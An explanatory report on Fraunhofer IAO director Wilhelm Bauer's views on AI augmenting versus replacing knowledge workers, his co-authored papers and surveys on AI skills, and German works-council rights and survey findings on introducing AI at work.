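# Wilhelm Bauer's view of human-AI collaboration in knowledge work

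## Who Bauer is and what he has said about AI at work

Wilhelm Bauer is a German mechanical engineer and one of the directors of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering IAO in Stuttgart, which studies how people, technology and organisation fit together in companies. The institute belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German network of applied research institutes. Bauer argues that AI should support workers and that its effect on jobs depends on how companies design the work around it. He also argues that its success depends on training, understandable systems and cooperation between employers and employees.

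Arguments about AI at work are usually about whether it augments people or substitutes for them. Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better or faster, while substitution means using it to take over a task or job that a person did. The same program can be used for both. For example, a translation program augments a translator who corrects its drafts, but replaces the translator if the firm sends those drafts out unread. The difference matters most in knowledge work, such as analysis, planning, advice and research, where people work mainly with information and judgement.

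German writers on the subject often speak of assistance systems, meaning software or machines that inform, advise or relieve a person carrying out a task. *Hybride Intelligenz*, an article on AI in knowledge-intensive fields, applies the term both to generative systems such as ChatGPT and to AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human input. Such agents don't fit easily with the idea that the person is still doing the work.

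In Germany, a works council (Betriebsrat) is the body that a company's employees elect to represent them in dealings with the employer. Co-determination (Mitbestimmung) is the legal right of employee representatives to take part in certain company decisions, and sometimes to block them.

### His posts, past and present

Bauer studied at the University of Stuttgart and wrote his doctoral thesis there on a system for virtual ergonomic work design. According to Fraunhofer IAO's biography of him, he then headed the institute's Work Design department and later its centre for new work and virtual environments, and became deputy director. He succeeded Dieter Spath as head of the institute on 1 October 2013 (Fraunhofer IAO, 2013).

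Bauer is one of the five people who now run the institute, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *Empowering you*. Rudolf-Diesel-Medaille's *Kurztext Prof. Dr.-Ing. Wilhelm Bauer* (2025), in German, says he has led it since 2013, and did so as its executive head until the end of 2022. Fraunhofer IAO's *Management team* gives the same dates for the executive post. The English biography is less clear. One sentence has him staying as director only "until the end of 2022", which makes it look as though he has since left, but that date marks the end of his time as executive director.

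Two of his other posts gave him a voice in AI policy. An older profile on the OECD's AI website, *Wilhelm Bauer*, lists him as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and as co-head of the working group on work and human-machine interaction at Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI that the federal research ministry founded in 2017. He no longer co-heads the working group. The network's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025) names Elisabeth André of the University of Augsburg and Matthias Peissner, a colleague of Bauer's at the institute, as its heads, and Bauer as an ordinary member. The group's web page, *WG 2*, still lists him as a member, alongside people from the trade unions IG Metall and ver.di and from the confederation of German employers. His current biography doesn't mention the Commission's expert group, so he probably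 no longer holds that post.

### Robots and "our jobs"

Bauer's own words on AI at work come mostly from short, undated interviews. The German research centre in New York (DWIH New York) published the one with his best-known line as *The Role Played by Humans Will Change Considerably*. It introduces him as executive director of his institute and chairman of Fraunhofer's group for innovation research. He became chairman in 2017 and, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *Neuer Vorsitz im Fraunhofer-Verbund Innovationsforschung* (2023), handed the role to Jakob Edler in July 2023. His post as executive director ended earlier, so the interview must date from between 2017 and the end of 2022.

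When asked whether people would become less important, Bauer said their role would change considerably. Software, robots and other automated systems would perform more and more tasks, above all highly formalised and structured ones, and machines would take on more of the physical work. People would design concepts and organise, control and monitor the processes. He said robots will "take our jobs" only if we keep the old structures and merely automate them further, and that new jobs will only come from new products and services.

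In Bauer's view, a firm that automates one step of a process after another while selling the same thing in the same quantity needs fewer people each time and has no other work planned for the rest. If it instead rebuilds the process and puts the freed hours into a new service, it has work to offer them.

Bauer's claim that new jobs require new products is weaker than it sounds, because new products may not be enough to create those jobs. He does not say how many jobs there would be, when they would come, or whether the people who lost the old tasks would get them. A firm could staff a new service with new hires instead. Bauer is careful on this last point, saying that if further training improves workers' skills, "many of them" will be able to move to higher-level activities. He does not discuss the rest in the interview.

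Bauer never uses the words "artificial intelligence" there. He talks about robots, connected factory systems, tablets and smartwatches in production control. Applying the line to AI in offices goes beyond what he said, though it is a fair extension because he does mention software. He drew the boundary between people and machines to suit factories, with machines doing structured and physical tasks and people planning and supervising. Applying that boundary to systems that draft and plan requires a new argument.

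### Checking, explaining, overruling

The interview in which he speaks directly about AI, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Wilhelm Bauer*, is also undated. It must have taken place after the company survey he co-wrote, because he draws on its results, and before September 2025, because he appears as co-head of the working group.

Bauer says he is not worried that work will run out because of AI. He expects job profiles to change when intelligent machines support people, and work will tend to become more flexible and mobile. He gives no figures to support his view that work will not run out, and it reads more as a considered attitude than as a testable forecast.

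Bauer says developers of self-learning systems must always check the results for plausibility and validity, including with a view to data the system might receive later. These systems keep changing, so a result that was right last month may not be right now. Such work takes autonomy and a sense of responsibility, and Bauer asks for both from the employees who use the systems too. He wants AI experts to be able to judge the consequences for individuals and society, so that they can recognise undesirable or illegal developments and possibly stop them.

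This kind of checking requires knowledge of the field. Bauer says that digital skills are not enough and that anyone who wants to apply AI in industrial production must know production thoroughly. He expects initiative, creativity and problem-solving to matter more, and the ability to carry out uniform routine tasks conscientiously to matter less.

Bauer adds that knowledge and judgement are not enough for a mature use of AI. People also need latitude to decide and act, which discussions of AI training often leave out. Without it, an employee may see that a recommendation is wrong and still have to follow it. Bauer connects this with explainable AI, a set of methods that show users how a model works, what effect to expect and where it systematically errs. Many AI systems are a "black box" in which the link between input and output is hard or impossible to interpret. Explanations, he says,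 allow users to change the result or even challenge a decision. However, an explanation only provides grounds for a challenge. Whether the challenge has any effect depends on the rules of the workplace, which is presumably why he asks for latitude as well.

A case from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative on responsible AI, illustrates the problem Bauer describes. He co-chaired its working group on the future of work, whose findings appear in the *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021), a text by the group rather than by Bauer himself. Students interviewed companies about AI they had tried out, including a system for managing citizens' complaints. The system did not give technicians the information they needed to judge a case themselves, and one user complained of "a real lack of clarity about the results". The group concluded that explanations have to fit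 the actual work situation. This is one case from a set of thirty interviews, so it does not show how common the problem is.

The same report differs slightly from Bauer on training. Bauer says companies prefer to teach AI skills on the job and for the specific task. The group found that training by a system's designers does not make workers independent, and recommended general AI training that is not tied to one application. Both could be right, because Bauer is describing what companies do. But someone who has learned only to operate a tool is poorly prepared to dispute its results, an ability Bauer asks for a few lines later.

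### Work that is less tied to a place

In the New York interview, Bauer lists remote monitoring, remote service and remote control as examples of flexible and mobile work. These let workers do from home work that used to require them to be in a certain place at a certain time. He sees this as a chance to reconcile work and family.

He returned to the subject during a coronavirus lockdown, in Fraunhofer IAO's *The pandemic was like pressing fast-forward*, which is also undated. He thought working from home would stay above its earlier level. When asked whether the way work is structured would change lastingly, he first said he did not know, but a few sentences later said he believed it would. In his account, the technology had already existed, but poor connections and the ritual of going to work in the morning and coming home in the evening had held people back. He admitted that he missed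 personal contact a lot.

Bauer also makes his clearest remark on office work in this interview. He expects digital assistants in knowledge work to change the way people work and live substantially and lastingly. In the same answer he predicts that AI, robotics and process automation will make company processes "mostly automated". These predictions are hard to reconcile, because an assistant leaves the task with the person, while a mostly automated process takes over most of it. Bauer does not say how he would divide the work between the two.

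### The argument in steps

None of the interviews contains the whole argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Software and machines take over structured routine tasks and work that is strenuous or harmful to health. This is a forecast, with a value inside it, since Bauer welcomes the end of harmful work.
2. People move towards design, control and judgement. This is a forecast too, and he limits it to "many" workers.
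3. The move succeeds if employers train people, and if companies change their structures and bring out new products. These are conditions, and he does not predict that companies will meet them.
4. Users must be able to understand the system, check its output and contest it. He presents this as a condition for mature use. It is also a value, because a company could run a system profitably without giving anybody that right.
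5. The outcome is therefore open to choice. In his words, digitisation is "something we can influence".

The last step depends on whom Bauer means by "we". In the New York interview he mostly means Germany, which he considers well placed because its manufacturers know their fields of application and because it has a "social partnership system that functions well", meaning established cooperation between employers and organised labour. A country can choose to train people and a board can choose to develop new products, but a single clerk can choose very little and shares in the decision only through a union or a works council. Bauer says the partnership is very helpful for shaping digital work responsibly, but he does not explain how.

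The texts he co-signed go a little further. In *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on the future of work*, a post of 25 September 2020, Yuko Harayama and Bauer set their group the task of studying how AI can "empower workers and increase productivity" while preserving job quality, health and safety. They stressed that trade unions were represented, for "complementary points of view and intense discussions", but by the following year GPAI counted only one trade unionist among 34 experts, compared with seven people from industry. In the foreword of November 2021, which they signed with Matthias Peissner, they speak of workers and employers designing the future of work together, and extend the aim from preserving job quality to preserving "or even" improving it.

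### Works councils, generative AI and agents

Bauer's one remark about works councils by name comes from the lockdown interview. Many companies had tried out new models of work on the spot, he said, and the works council agreements "weren't drafted until later". He was talking about emergency arrangements, not about AI, but he liked that order. He thought German society was too attached to planning first and implementing last, and he hoped the willingness to experiment would outlive the crisis. This enthusiasm is at odds with his praise of social partnership, because a works council that hears about a system after its introduction has less left to shape. He may see living laboratories, where companies test new ideas in practice and evaluate them, as the way to combine experimentation with social partnership. In an undated quotation in Computer & Automation's *Details of the planned Future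 Work Lab*, Bauer counts unions, along with employees and managers, among the intended visitors to the lab, a demonstration centre for the digital workplace.

Generative AI and AI agents do not come up in any of the three interviews. Bauer comes closest to discussing agents in the 2020 post, which proposes experiments on delegating decisions to AI systems "with a focus on trust" but takes no position on how much to delegate. He is listed as an editor, not an author, of more recent publications from the institute. *Potenziale Generativer KI für den Mittelstand*, by Kintz, Beinhauer and colleagues, covers generative AI in mid-sized firms. *Leitfaden zu Strategie und Wandel für den KI-Einsatz*, by Braun, Leuteritz and colleagues, covers strategy and change when companies introduce AI.

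The organisations around Bauer have been more explicit than he has about which tasks people should keep and about works councils. The working group at Plattform Lernende Systeme drew up criteria for human-machine interaction under which, according to the summary on the science news service idw, companies should not hand AI the tasks that motivate people, teach them something and keep them healthy. That is a stricter test than Bauer's division between routine and judgement, because a routine task can also teach a beginner the trade. His institute Fraunhofer IAO's *Betriebsrat* (2025), a programme for an event on AI, calls works councils important for success because they know what the workforce needs, and objects to the common view of them as an obstacle. In November 2026 the institute and the services union ver.di followed with ten joint theses on good work with AI, Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute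 Arbeit mit KI* (2026), aimed at combining innovation with the interests of employees.

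## The papers and company survey he co-wrote

The papers Bauer wrote with colleagues around 2020 go further than his interviews, in which he does not say how a company should divide work between people and AI. The papers describe what can happen to a job, how a company can work out which skills it will need, and which tasks a person should keep. They all predate ChatGPT, so Bauer and his colleagues were thinking mainly of systems that recognise patterns, make forecasts and recommend decisions.

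### Two paths for the same job

The earliest is Bauer and Vocke's *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper for a 2019 conference. They expect existing jobs to disappear, new job profiles to emerge and demand for highly qualified staff to rise greatly. This is blunter than Bauer's interview remark that he is not worried about work running out, though both can be true, since jobs can disappear without the total amount of work falling. They hope that new forms of human-machine interaction will keep people in a central role, which they think requires cultural as well as technical change.

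By 2021 Bauer and his co-authors were less sure of the direction. In *KI-Kompetenzentwicklung bei Sach- und Produktionsarbeit*, André, Bauer and colleagues (2021) assume that purely routine work will shrink and that work requiring people to respond to changing situations will grow, but they admit that it is still largely unclear whether and how this will happen. Some studies they cite predict more jobs and more demanding work, while others predict job losses, deskilling and insecurity.

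The authors do not pick a side. They describe two ideal types instead. On the upgrading path, which puts the human at the centre, work becomes more demanding and more connected, so people need more skill. On the substitution path, which puts the machine at the centre, jobs split into complex work for the highly qualified and simple work for everyone else, and people with middling qualifications lose ground. Crossing the two paths with two kinds of work gives four outcomes:

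| | Upgrading: human at the centre | Substitution: machine at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Work under changing conditions** | Skilled work and knowledge work | Tending a process that the machine runs |
| **Routine work** | Semi-skilled work, including work with people | Full automation, with leftover tasks for people |

Upgrading in this table is close to augmentation, but it concerns how much skill a job takes rather than who does the task. An assistant that guides a newcomer through a form augments the newcomer's work but may lower the skill the job requires. This is consistent with the table, where routine work leads only to semi-skilled jobs even with the human at the centre.

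The outlook is worst for clerical case work (Sacharbeit), office work that takes a case, such as an application or a claim, from receipt to decision. Following a 2016 study by Arntz and colleagues, Bauer and his co-authors sort activities into routine, manual and abstract ones. Filling in forms, writing letters and calculating are routine. Interpreting rules, advising and negotiating are abstract. Manual activities also include dealing with people and reacting to what one sees and hears. Automation first displaces routine activities that use structured, unambiguous data, and the authors expect it to spread to messier data later.

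Bauer and his co-authors conclude that the main effect for case workers is a shift towards manual "and thus simpler" tasks, whereas in manufacturing companies they expect abstract work to gain strongly. The finding on case workers fits poorly with Bauer's general forecast that people will move towards design, control and judgement. It comes from the co-authors' reading of the literature, not from their own survey, and they put no number on it.

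### From a role to a training plan

In the September 2021 white paper *Kompetenzentwicklung für KI*, André and Bauer propose a six-step process for companies that prefer the upgrading path. Their ten co-authors include people from the chipmaker Infineon and the German Trade Union Confederation.

1. **Roles.** The company sets out who is responsible for what in each department. It also lists what the department is not responsible for, so that job profiles do not fill up with unnecessary demands. Managers and specialists write the descriptions, with advice from the personnel department and the works council.
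2. **Division of tasks.** Each department lists the detailed tasks of every role and settles how people and AI will share them. The authors think only the department itself can do this, because it takes close knowledge of the daily work.
3. **Required skills.** For every task, the company names the skills a person needs to do it well.
4. **Target profiles.** The company decides how strong each skill has to be in each role.
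5. **Gap analysis.** It compares each employee with the target. A supervisor can draft the assessment alone and discuss it afterwards, or draft it together with the employee. The authors consider the joint version harder to manage but better for motivation and acceptance.
6. **Training.** The company picks courses and exercises that close the gaps. People have to apply what they learn, since in the authors' view a skill only develops through independent use.

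The skills fall into three groups, though few employees need all of them. The first, subject and basic knowledge, covers the trade itself, ordinary digital skills and an awareness of what the company's AI cannot do. The second, dealing with AI systems, ranges from programming, for those who build them, to judging when to trust a result and knowing how to intervene. The third, shaping the context of AI, covers communication, self-organisation, decision-making and leadership.

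Bauer and his co-authors say a person has a skill only if they have the ability, permission and motivation. Permission is close to the latitude Bauer asks for in his interview, but the paper counts it as given once the company has assigned a role and its tasks. How much an employee may decide therefore depends on the first two steps. The authors want companies to identify the skills in close consultation with employees, but the works council only advises on the role descriptions.

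### An illustration: the claims clerk

In this invented example, a clerk at an insurance company receives forty water damage claims a day, thirty of them simple. The insurer introduces an AI assistant that reads each claim, checks it against the policy, proposes a payment and drafts the reply.

Each cell of the table now describes a job the insurer could create:

- **Skilled work.** The assistant prepares the thirty simple claims, which gives the clerk more time for the ten difficult ones. She rings the plumber, interprets the exclusion clause and negotiates with the policyholder.
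- **Process tending.** The assistant decides the ten difficult claims as well. The clerk watches a queue on a screen and steps in when the system stalls.
- **Semi-skilled work.** The assistant guides a newcomer with little training through the simple claims, and the newcomer talks to the customers.
- **Full automation.** The insurer pays the thirty simple claims without anyone looking at them. Somebody still types in the letters that the system cannot read.

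The software could be much the same in all four cases. What differs is who decides.

Suppose the insurer wants skilled work and follows the six steps. It makes the clerk responsible for payment decisions and her team leader accountable for the results. It lets the assistant propose a sum, which she can accept, change or reject. It lists what she needs, such as knowledge of policy terms and building damage, the ability to spot bad proposals and the ability to explain a refusal. It sets the target for judging the assistant's proposals at four on a scale of one to five. She and her team leader agree that she is at two, because she tends to accept proposals she has no time to check. She trains by working through old claims in which some proposals are deliberately wrong, and then by handling live claims alongside an experienced colleague.

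Suppose that at the second step the insurer decides she will only release the assistant's proposals. The remaining four steps still work, but they now lead to a lower target for subject knowledge, no gap to close and an afternoon's training. The insurer would have planned a process-tending job as carefully as a skilled one. The six steps help a company carry out its decision about the division of labour, but they give no guidance on which division to choose.

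### Which tasks the person keeps

An earlier paper from the same working group at Plattform Lernende Systeme, *Kriterien für die Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion bei KI* (2020), is more help with that choice. Huchler led the team of eleven authors, which included Bauer. The paper sets out twelve criteria under four headings: protection of the individual, trustworthiness, a sensible division of labour, and working conditions that help people develop.

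The criterion that bears most directly on the clerk is that motivating and instructive tasks should stay with people. The authors add that AI should not narrow people's room to act and should widen it if possible. Under this criterion, the insurer could hardly give the assistant the ten difficult claims and leave the clerk watching a queue. Some of the thirty simple claims may even have to stay with people, for the sake of beginners. A separate criterion deals with lost practice. Where AI takes over much of the work, people may have fewer chances to gain experience, so the authors want developers to design systems that let users keep learning.

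Bauer and his co-authors want everyone to be able to tell at any moment whether the person or the system is in charge of a step. They also want rules for handing over control, for example when the system is out of its depth or the person wants to intervene. How much responsibility users carry should depend on how much control they have. The group's press release, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Kriterien für KI im Unternehmen* (2020), says more plainly that people who are to answer for a system's actions must be able to break off the interaction or decide against its recommendation. An insurer cannot fairly blame a clerk for a wrong payment if she had no button for rejecting the system's proposal, or no time to use it.

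Under the criteria, transparency means giving users basic information about how a system works, what it is for, what data it uses and how it reaches its conclusions. The level of detail can vary with the user's role. The authors also warn companies not to build unresolved conflicts into the software, such as the one between speed, cost and quality. If the assistant sets the clerk a pace of forty claims a day and also prompts her to check each one thoroughly, she gets the blame for a contradiction that management should have settled. The press release adds that office assistants process sensitive data on how people work, which employers must not use to monitor individual performance. For the clerk, this data would include a record of how often she overrules the assistant.

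On trust and responsibility, Huchler and his co-authors refer to the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, on which Bauer served. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and transparency. The working group applied both to the workplace, where oversight means asking who can stop the system during a shift and whether that person understands it well enough to do so.

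Bauer and his co-authors concede that companies still have to work out the criteria for each case, and that the parties will have to negotiate conflicts of interest within existing law. They do not rank the twelve criteria. If the insurer could save the most money on the ten difficult claims, the clerk can cite a good argument from the catalogue but cannot enforce it.

### What fifty specialists and managers reported

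The survey gives some idea of how far companies shared these aims. André and colleagues ran it online between 1 May and 15 July 2021, advertised it on their institutes' websites, by mail and on social media, and evaluated 50 responses. Four in five respondents were managers or specialists, and more than half worked in companies with over 250 employees.

Fifty-seven per cent of respondents said their company had already introduced AI applications, with prototypes about as common as systems in regular use. A quarter said theirs had none. Respondents named productivity 23 times as a driver of AI use, flexibility 21 times and customer requirements 18 times. The most frequently named obstacle was doubt about profitability, with 24 mentions, followed by staff qualifications with 21 and staff acceptance with 18.

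Bauer and his co-authors conclude that companies were following a technical logic of rationalisation, with only a few explicit signs of a human-centred approach. The questionnaire spread partly through institutes that promote such an approach, so the respondents probably knew more about it than most managers do, which would make the result even more sobering for Bauer.

Half of the respondents did not expect AI to change whole occupations, while a quarter did. They thought change within jobs was more likely. Some 53 per cent said that employees faced additional demands, and 20 per cent said that demands were falling away. In their own words, respondents hoped for relief from routine and more time for customers. They also mentioned fears of job losses and of a "robotisation" of work that leaves people too little room to decide.

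About half of the respondents said that employees in their company already had specific AI skills, and 38 per cent saw gaps. According to the survey report, companies can rarely find people who know both the technology and the field. When asked what AI work requires, respondents put subject knowledge first with 30 mentions, against 26 for AI skills. This fits Bauer's view that digital skills are not enough, but it fits less well with a sample profile in the white paper. There, André and Bauer expect subject expertise to become less important for a financial controller once AI helps with forecasts and checks. They still want her to decide which results to show to management, and it is hard to see how she could do that well while knowing less. The scores in the profile are André and Bauer's own estimates, which they offer only as an illustration.

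Fifty-one per cent of respondents said their company already offered AI training. The authors report a preference for in-house seminars and learning on the job, but the ratings they give are for companies' general training programmes. On a scale from one to four, in-house seminars scored 3.41, learning at the workplace 3.03 and external seminars 3.00, so only in-house seminars stand out.

The answers on who gets AI training are more troubling. Specialists received 36 per cent of the mentions and managers 35 per cent, against 15 per cent for unskilled and semi-skilled workers and 11 per cent for temporary agency workers. Some companies may employ few people in the last two groups, which would lower their share. Even so, Bauer's whole argument depends on training, and it was going mainly to people who already had good positions. Bauer and his co-authors call for suitable courses for the others,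 to keep them employable and business processes reliable.

A survey of fifty decision-makers cannot show how common any of this was in German companies. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 57 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and this sample was not random, because people chose to take part. The survey also provides little information about clerical work in particular. Nearly half of the respondents worked in roles that span several areas, so the authors largely gave up separating office work from production.

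The larger gap is that the survey mostly leaves out the people who would use the systems. The authors acknowledge that their respondents saw daily operations indirectly and sometimes had limited insight into what the workforce expected. They also surveyed each person only once and did not measure whether companies that trained more staff did better with AI. The survey therefore shows that managers saw a need for training, but not whether training leads to better jobs.

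In September 2021 Bauer chaired a public online discussion in which five experts commented on the results and largely endorsed them. This was not an independent check, since Andrea Stich of Infineon had co-written the white paper and Sascha Stowasser, of an institute for applied work science, had co-written the 2020 criteria. Uta Kupfer of the union ver.di was more guarded about learning on the job, which she called sensible but a double-edged sword. According to the report, such learning can slow down work organised for efficiency.

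### The guides he edited

The two later guides that Bauer edited but did not write take up some of these points. For the one on generative AI, Kintz and colleagues questioned 48 experts. They recommend basic AI training for every employee, which goes well beyond what the companies in the 2021 survey were doing. For a first project, they prefer an assistant whose output people can check and correct, rather than full automation. They expect generative AI, unlike earlier AI, to affect nearly all digital work, so the need for judgement, as opposed to routine, protects fewer office tasks from AI than it seemed to in 2021.

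In the guide on strategy, Braun and colleagues say that AI should support the person making a critical decision about someone's life, not make the decision itself. They point out that European data protection law, with few exceptions, already forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A human must have real influence on the content of the decision, and a formal sign-off is not enough. For the invented insurer, this is a strong reason not to let the clerk release refusals without reading them.

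Both this guide and the 2021 report also justify the human role by what AI supposedly cannot do. André and colleagues wrote that intelligent systems could never fully replace human abilities or people's sense of responsibility. Braun and colleagues wrote that no AI system could learn as easily as people do, and that machines could not weigh moral reasons or show empathy. These beliefs reflected their time, and a company that reserves tasks for people because AI cannot do them has to reconsider which tasks to reserve whenever AI improves. The 2020 criteria give it a more lasting reason, because a task can be worth keeping for the clerk even when the assistant could do it.

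## Works councils, transparency and acceptance: rules and survey findings

In a German company, the works council has most of the power to enforce criteria like the working group's. Bauer does not explain how social partnership helps, but his colleagues in the working group do. They expect employees to accept an AI system more readily if the employer involves them early and is open about how it works. German law guarantees some of that involvement, but whether acceptance follows is much less certain.

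### What the law gives a works council

The main statute is the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz). Its strongest provision on AI is section 87(1) no. 6, which requires an employer to get the works council's consent before introducing or using technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts read "designed" broadly. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, the provision covers any technology that could monitor people, whatever the employer intends. Most AI at work therefore falls under it. If the employer and works council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

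Two rulings narrow this right. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court held that the works council had no right to consent when employees used ChatGPT through a web browser, because the employer had no access to data about their use and so could not monitor them. In December 2024 the regional labour court of Hesse held that data protection is not part of the right. The employer must still obey data protection law, but the works council cannot use section 87(1) no. 6 to force an agreement on where the company stores data or when it deletes it.

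Other rights apply earlier but are weaker. Under Section 90, an employer planning to use AI in work procedures must inform the works council in good time and discuss the plan with it. The employer must explain how the tool works and what effects it will have, but the works council cannot use Section 90 to block the plan.

Under Section 80(3) of the Act, an outside expert always counts as necessary when a company introduces or uses AI, so the employer cannot object that the works council already knows enough. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the scope and the cost. If they can't, the works council can ask a labour court to replace the employer's consent. Under Section 95(2a), guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss need the works council's consent even if they were drawn up with the help of AI.

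Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) point out in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* that the EU AI Act requires employers, among other things, to offer basic training to employees who work with AI. The Act also classes AI for employment and personnel management as high-risk. Employers who use a high-risk system at work have to tell the affected employees and their representatives beforehand. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and loosening the training duty, so the original text of the Act is no longer reliable on either point. The Austrian union GPA objects that the Act starts from the product and hardly deals with the particular conditions of working life.

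Data protection law goes further on transparency. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that people subject to fully automated decisions must receive a precise and understandable explanation, and that source code or complex formulas are not enough. Bitkom concludes that an employer who cannot explain such a system cannot use it lawfully. Bauer wants AI to be explainable, and the ruling makes this a duty for fully automated decisions, but it does not cover an assistant that only makes suggestions to a clerk.

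### Four phases for introducing AI

Stowasser and Suchy, in *Einführung von KI-Systemen in Unternehmen* (2020), describe how a company could go beyond these legal minimums. Bauer co-headed the working group behind the paper but is not one of its eleven authors, who include his colleague Matthias Peissner and Nadine Müller of ver.di. They divide the introduction of AI into four phases:

1. **Goals and impact.** Managers, employees and the works council agree on what the system is for. The company explains how it works, and together they estimate its effects on jobs, tasks and health.
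2. **Design.** They settle how people and the system will share the work and which personal data it may use. One suggestion is a "data vault" that only the employee concerned can open.
3. **Implementation.** The company trains people, adjusts their tasks and tries the system out in a pilot. It extends the system to everyone once it has reached an honest consensus with the employees.
4. **Evaluation.** The company reviews the system at regular intervals, because it keeps learning.

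The effort should depend on the risk. A camera that checks parts for defects and collects no personal data needs less discussion than a robot that adapts to the person beside it.

An ordinary works agreement is awkward for the fourth phase because the parties negotiate it for a system as it stands. Stowasser and Suchy therefore propose "living agreements" that the parties revise regularly as the system learns. They also suggest a permanent AI council, with equal numbers from both sides, to follow the changes. Such a council could easily deadlock, so it would need a tie-breaking rule.

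Their example is Elabo, a manufacturer with about 185 employees that worked with a start-up to develop an AI assistant for its assembly workers. The works council first used its rights to find out which personal data the assistant would record. Developers, works council and workers then met several times and negotiated a works agreement, which an expert from IG Metall checked. The developers built the system to fit the agreement. The case shows that this sequence can work in a mid-sized company, though the authors give no figures on whether the workers liked the result.

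They also identify a gap in co-determination law, which applies when technology can monitor behaviour or performance but was not designed for systems that use employee data to predict what people will do.

### An illustration: the activity log

Suppose the invented insurer from the claims example buys an AI office assistant that sorts the post and drafts letters. The software also logs which files each clerk opens, how long she spends on them and how often she rejects a draft.

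| Phase | What the insurer does | What the works council can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals and impact** | Plans to buy the assistant | Demand information and a discussion (section 90) and call in an expert (section 80) |
| **Design** | Decides what the log records and who may read it | Withhold consent until it is satisfied with the limits on monitoring (section 87) |
| **Implementation** | Starts a pilot in one department | Consent to the pilot only, on condition that it can inspect how the insurer uses the log |
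| **Evaluation** | Installs an update that ranks clerks by speed | Demand new negotiations, because the update allows a new kind of monitoring (section 87) |

Section 87 applies even if the insurer promises that nobody will ever look at the log, because the log makes monitoring possible. If the clerks instead used a public chatbot in their browsers and the insurer could not see what they typed, the works council would probably have no right to consent.

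A year later the insurer wants to use the log to predict which clerks are likely to resign. Stowasser and Suchy describe this gap. A works council that foresaw this use will have consented to the log only on condition that such predictions were banned. One that thought only about speed and errors is in a weaker position. If the insurer turns the predictions into guidelines for transfers or dismissals, section 95 gives the works council another chance to refuse.

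The clerk may care less about the log than about keeping the ten difficult claims. The works council can do much less for her on this, because the insurer only has to inform the council about the division of work and discuss it with them. The law is therefore stronger on surveillance than on the division of work, which matters most for Bauer's hope of more demanding jobs.

### What managers and works councils reported

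*Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) examines how companies handle these issues in practice. Martin Krzywdzinski, of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, used telephone interviews with managers in 385 firms and works councils in 224 of them, conducted between December 2023 and April 2024. He drew the firms at random within quotas for size and sector. All had a works council and at least 50 employees and were in sectors where AI is relatively common, so the results do not describe German firms in general.

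Of the works councils, 53 per cent said management regularly or always involved them when it introduced new technology, but only 40 per cent said it did so at the planning stage. Managers gave similar answers. In the other half of the firms, management involved works councils only occasionally or not at all, and there was more conflict. In these firms, 56 per cent of works councils disagreed with management about how early it should involve them, compared with 15 per cent in the more cooperative firms. On using AI to monitor performance, 39 per cent disagreed with management, compared with 13 per cent in the more cooperative firms.

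Acceptance was somewhat higher where the two sides cooperated. In the cooperative half, 24 per cent of managers and 36 per cent of works councils thought employees' acceptance of AI was low, compared with 38 and 47 per cent in the conflict-prone half. The works councils' gap of 11 points could be chance, because each half had little more than a hundred works councils and the margin of error is about 13 points. The managers' gap of 14 points is less likely to be chance. But managers' answers in the conflict-prone half were more divided, not more negative throughout, since slightly more of them also rated acceptance as high (32 per cent, against 28 per cent in the cooperative half).

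Krzywdzinski and Wotschack repeated the survey in 2025 with 440 managers and 233 works councils, and reached 160 of the original firms again. The split persisted, with 53 per cent of works councils again involved in introducing technology. But the share who rated acceptance as high rose from 15 to 25 per cent among managers and from 28 to 40 per cent among works councils.

The two papers contradict each other on who is more optimistic. In the first, managers rate acceptance higher than works councils do. In the second, works councils rate it higher, even for the 2024 figures. The labels are probably swapped in one of them. This does not affect the comparison between the two halves or the rise over time.

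The second survey is also relevant to Bauer's claim that new jobs can only come from new products and services. In 2025, 79 per cent of managers in firms using AI named automating work steps as a goal, and only 33 per cent named developing new products. Supporting employees with AI assistants was a goal for 57 per cent, up from 42 per cent a year earlier.

Firms that saw productivity gains used them for more than cutting jobs. According to their managers, 82 per cent used the time saved to improve products and remove errors, 68 per cent to create more demanding jobs and 40 per cent to save on staff. Firms could name several uses. Although the managers were describing their own decisions, their answers fit Bauer's view better than the goals do.

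### Why cooperation may not cause acceptance

Krzywdzinski reads the first survey as confirmation that involving employees makes them more willing to accept change. The data do not support that conclusion, partly because managers and works councils estimated the mood among employees, who were not surveyed. A works council that struggles to get documents from management may see more discontent than one that management consults.

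Cooperation was somewhat more common in larger firms and in information, finance and technical services. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that acceptance was also higher in those services, and in firms with more graduates. A software company may therefore consult its works council and have staff who like AI without one causing the other. Krzywdzinski thinks that long-standing traditions between management and works council play a large part, and these could build trust in management well before a firm introduces AI.

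Acceptance may also lead to consultation, because managers will find it easier to consult people about a tool that nobody fears. A company that plans to cut jobs with AI may avoid involving its works council, and its employees may reject the AI because of the cuts.

Acceptance rose between the surveys although involvement did not, which points to another influence. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that people had gained experience with chatbots, often in private, and that firms' use of productivity gains helped. Involvement may still have an effect of its own.

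The surveys provide even less evidence on transparency. In the first, 41 per cent of works councils in the cooperative half said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use, compared with 11 per cent in the other half. Information and involvement occurred together, so the figures cannot show which mattered. They also concern what management told the works council, whereas Bauer's point about explainable AI concerns what a user learns about a result on her screen.

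Transparency could even lower acceptance. For example, a clerk who learns that the assistant records every draft she rejects has more reason to object to it. Bauer should count her objection as a success, even if a manager who hoped for acceptance would not, because he wants explanations to help users challenge a system.

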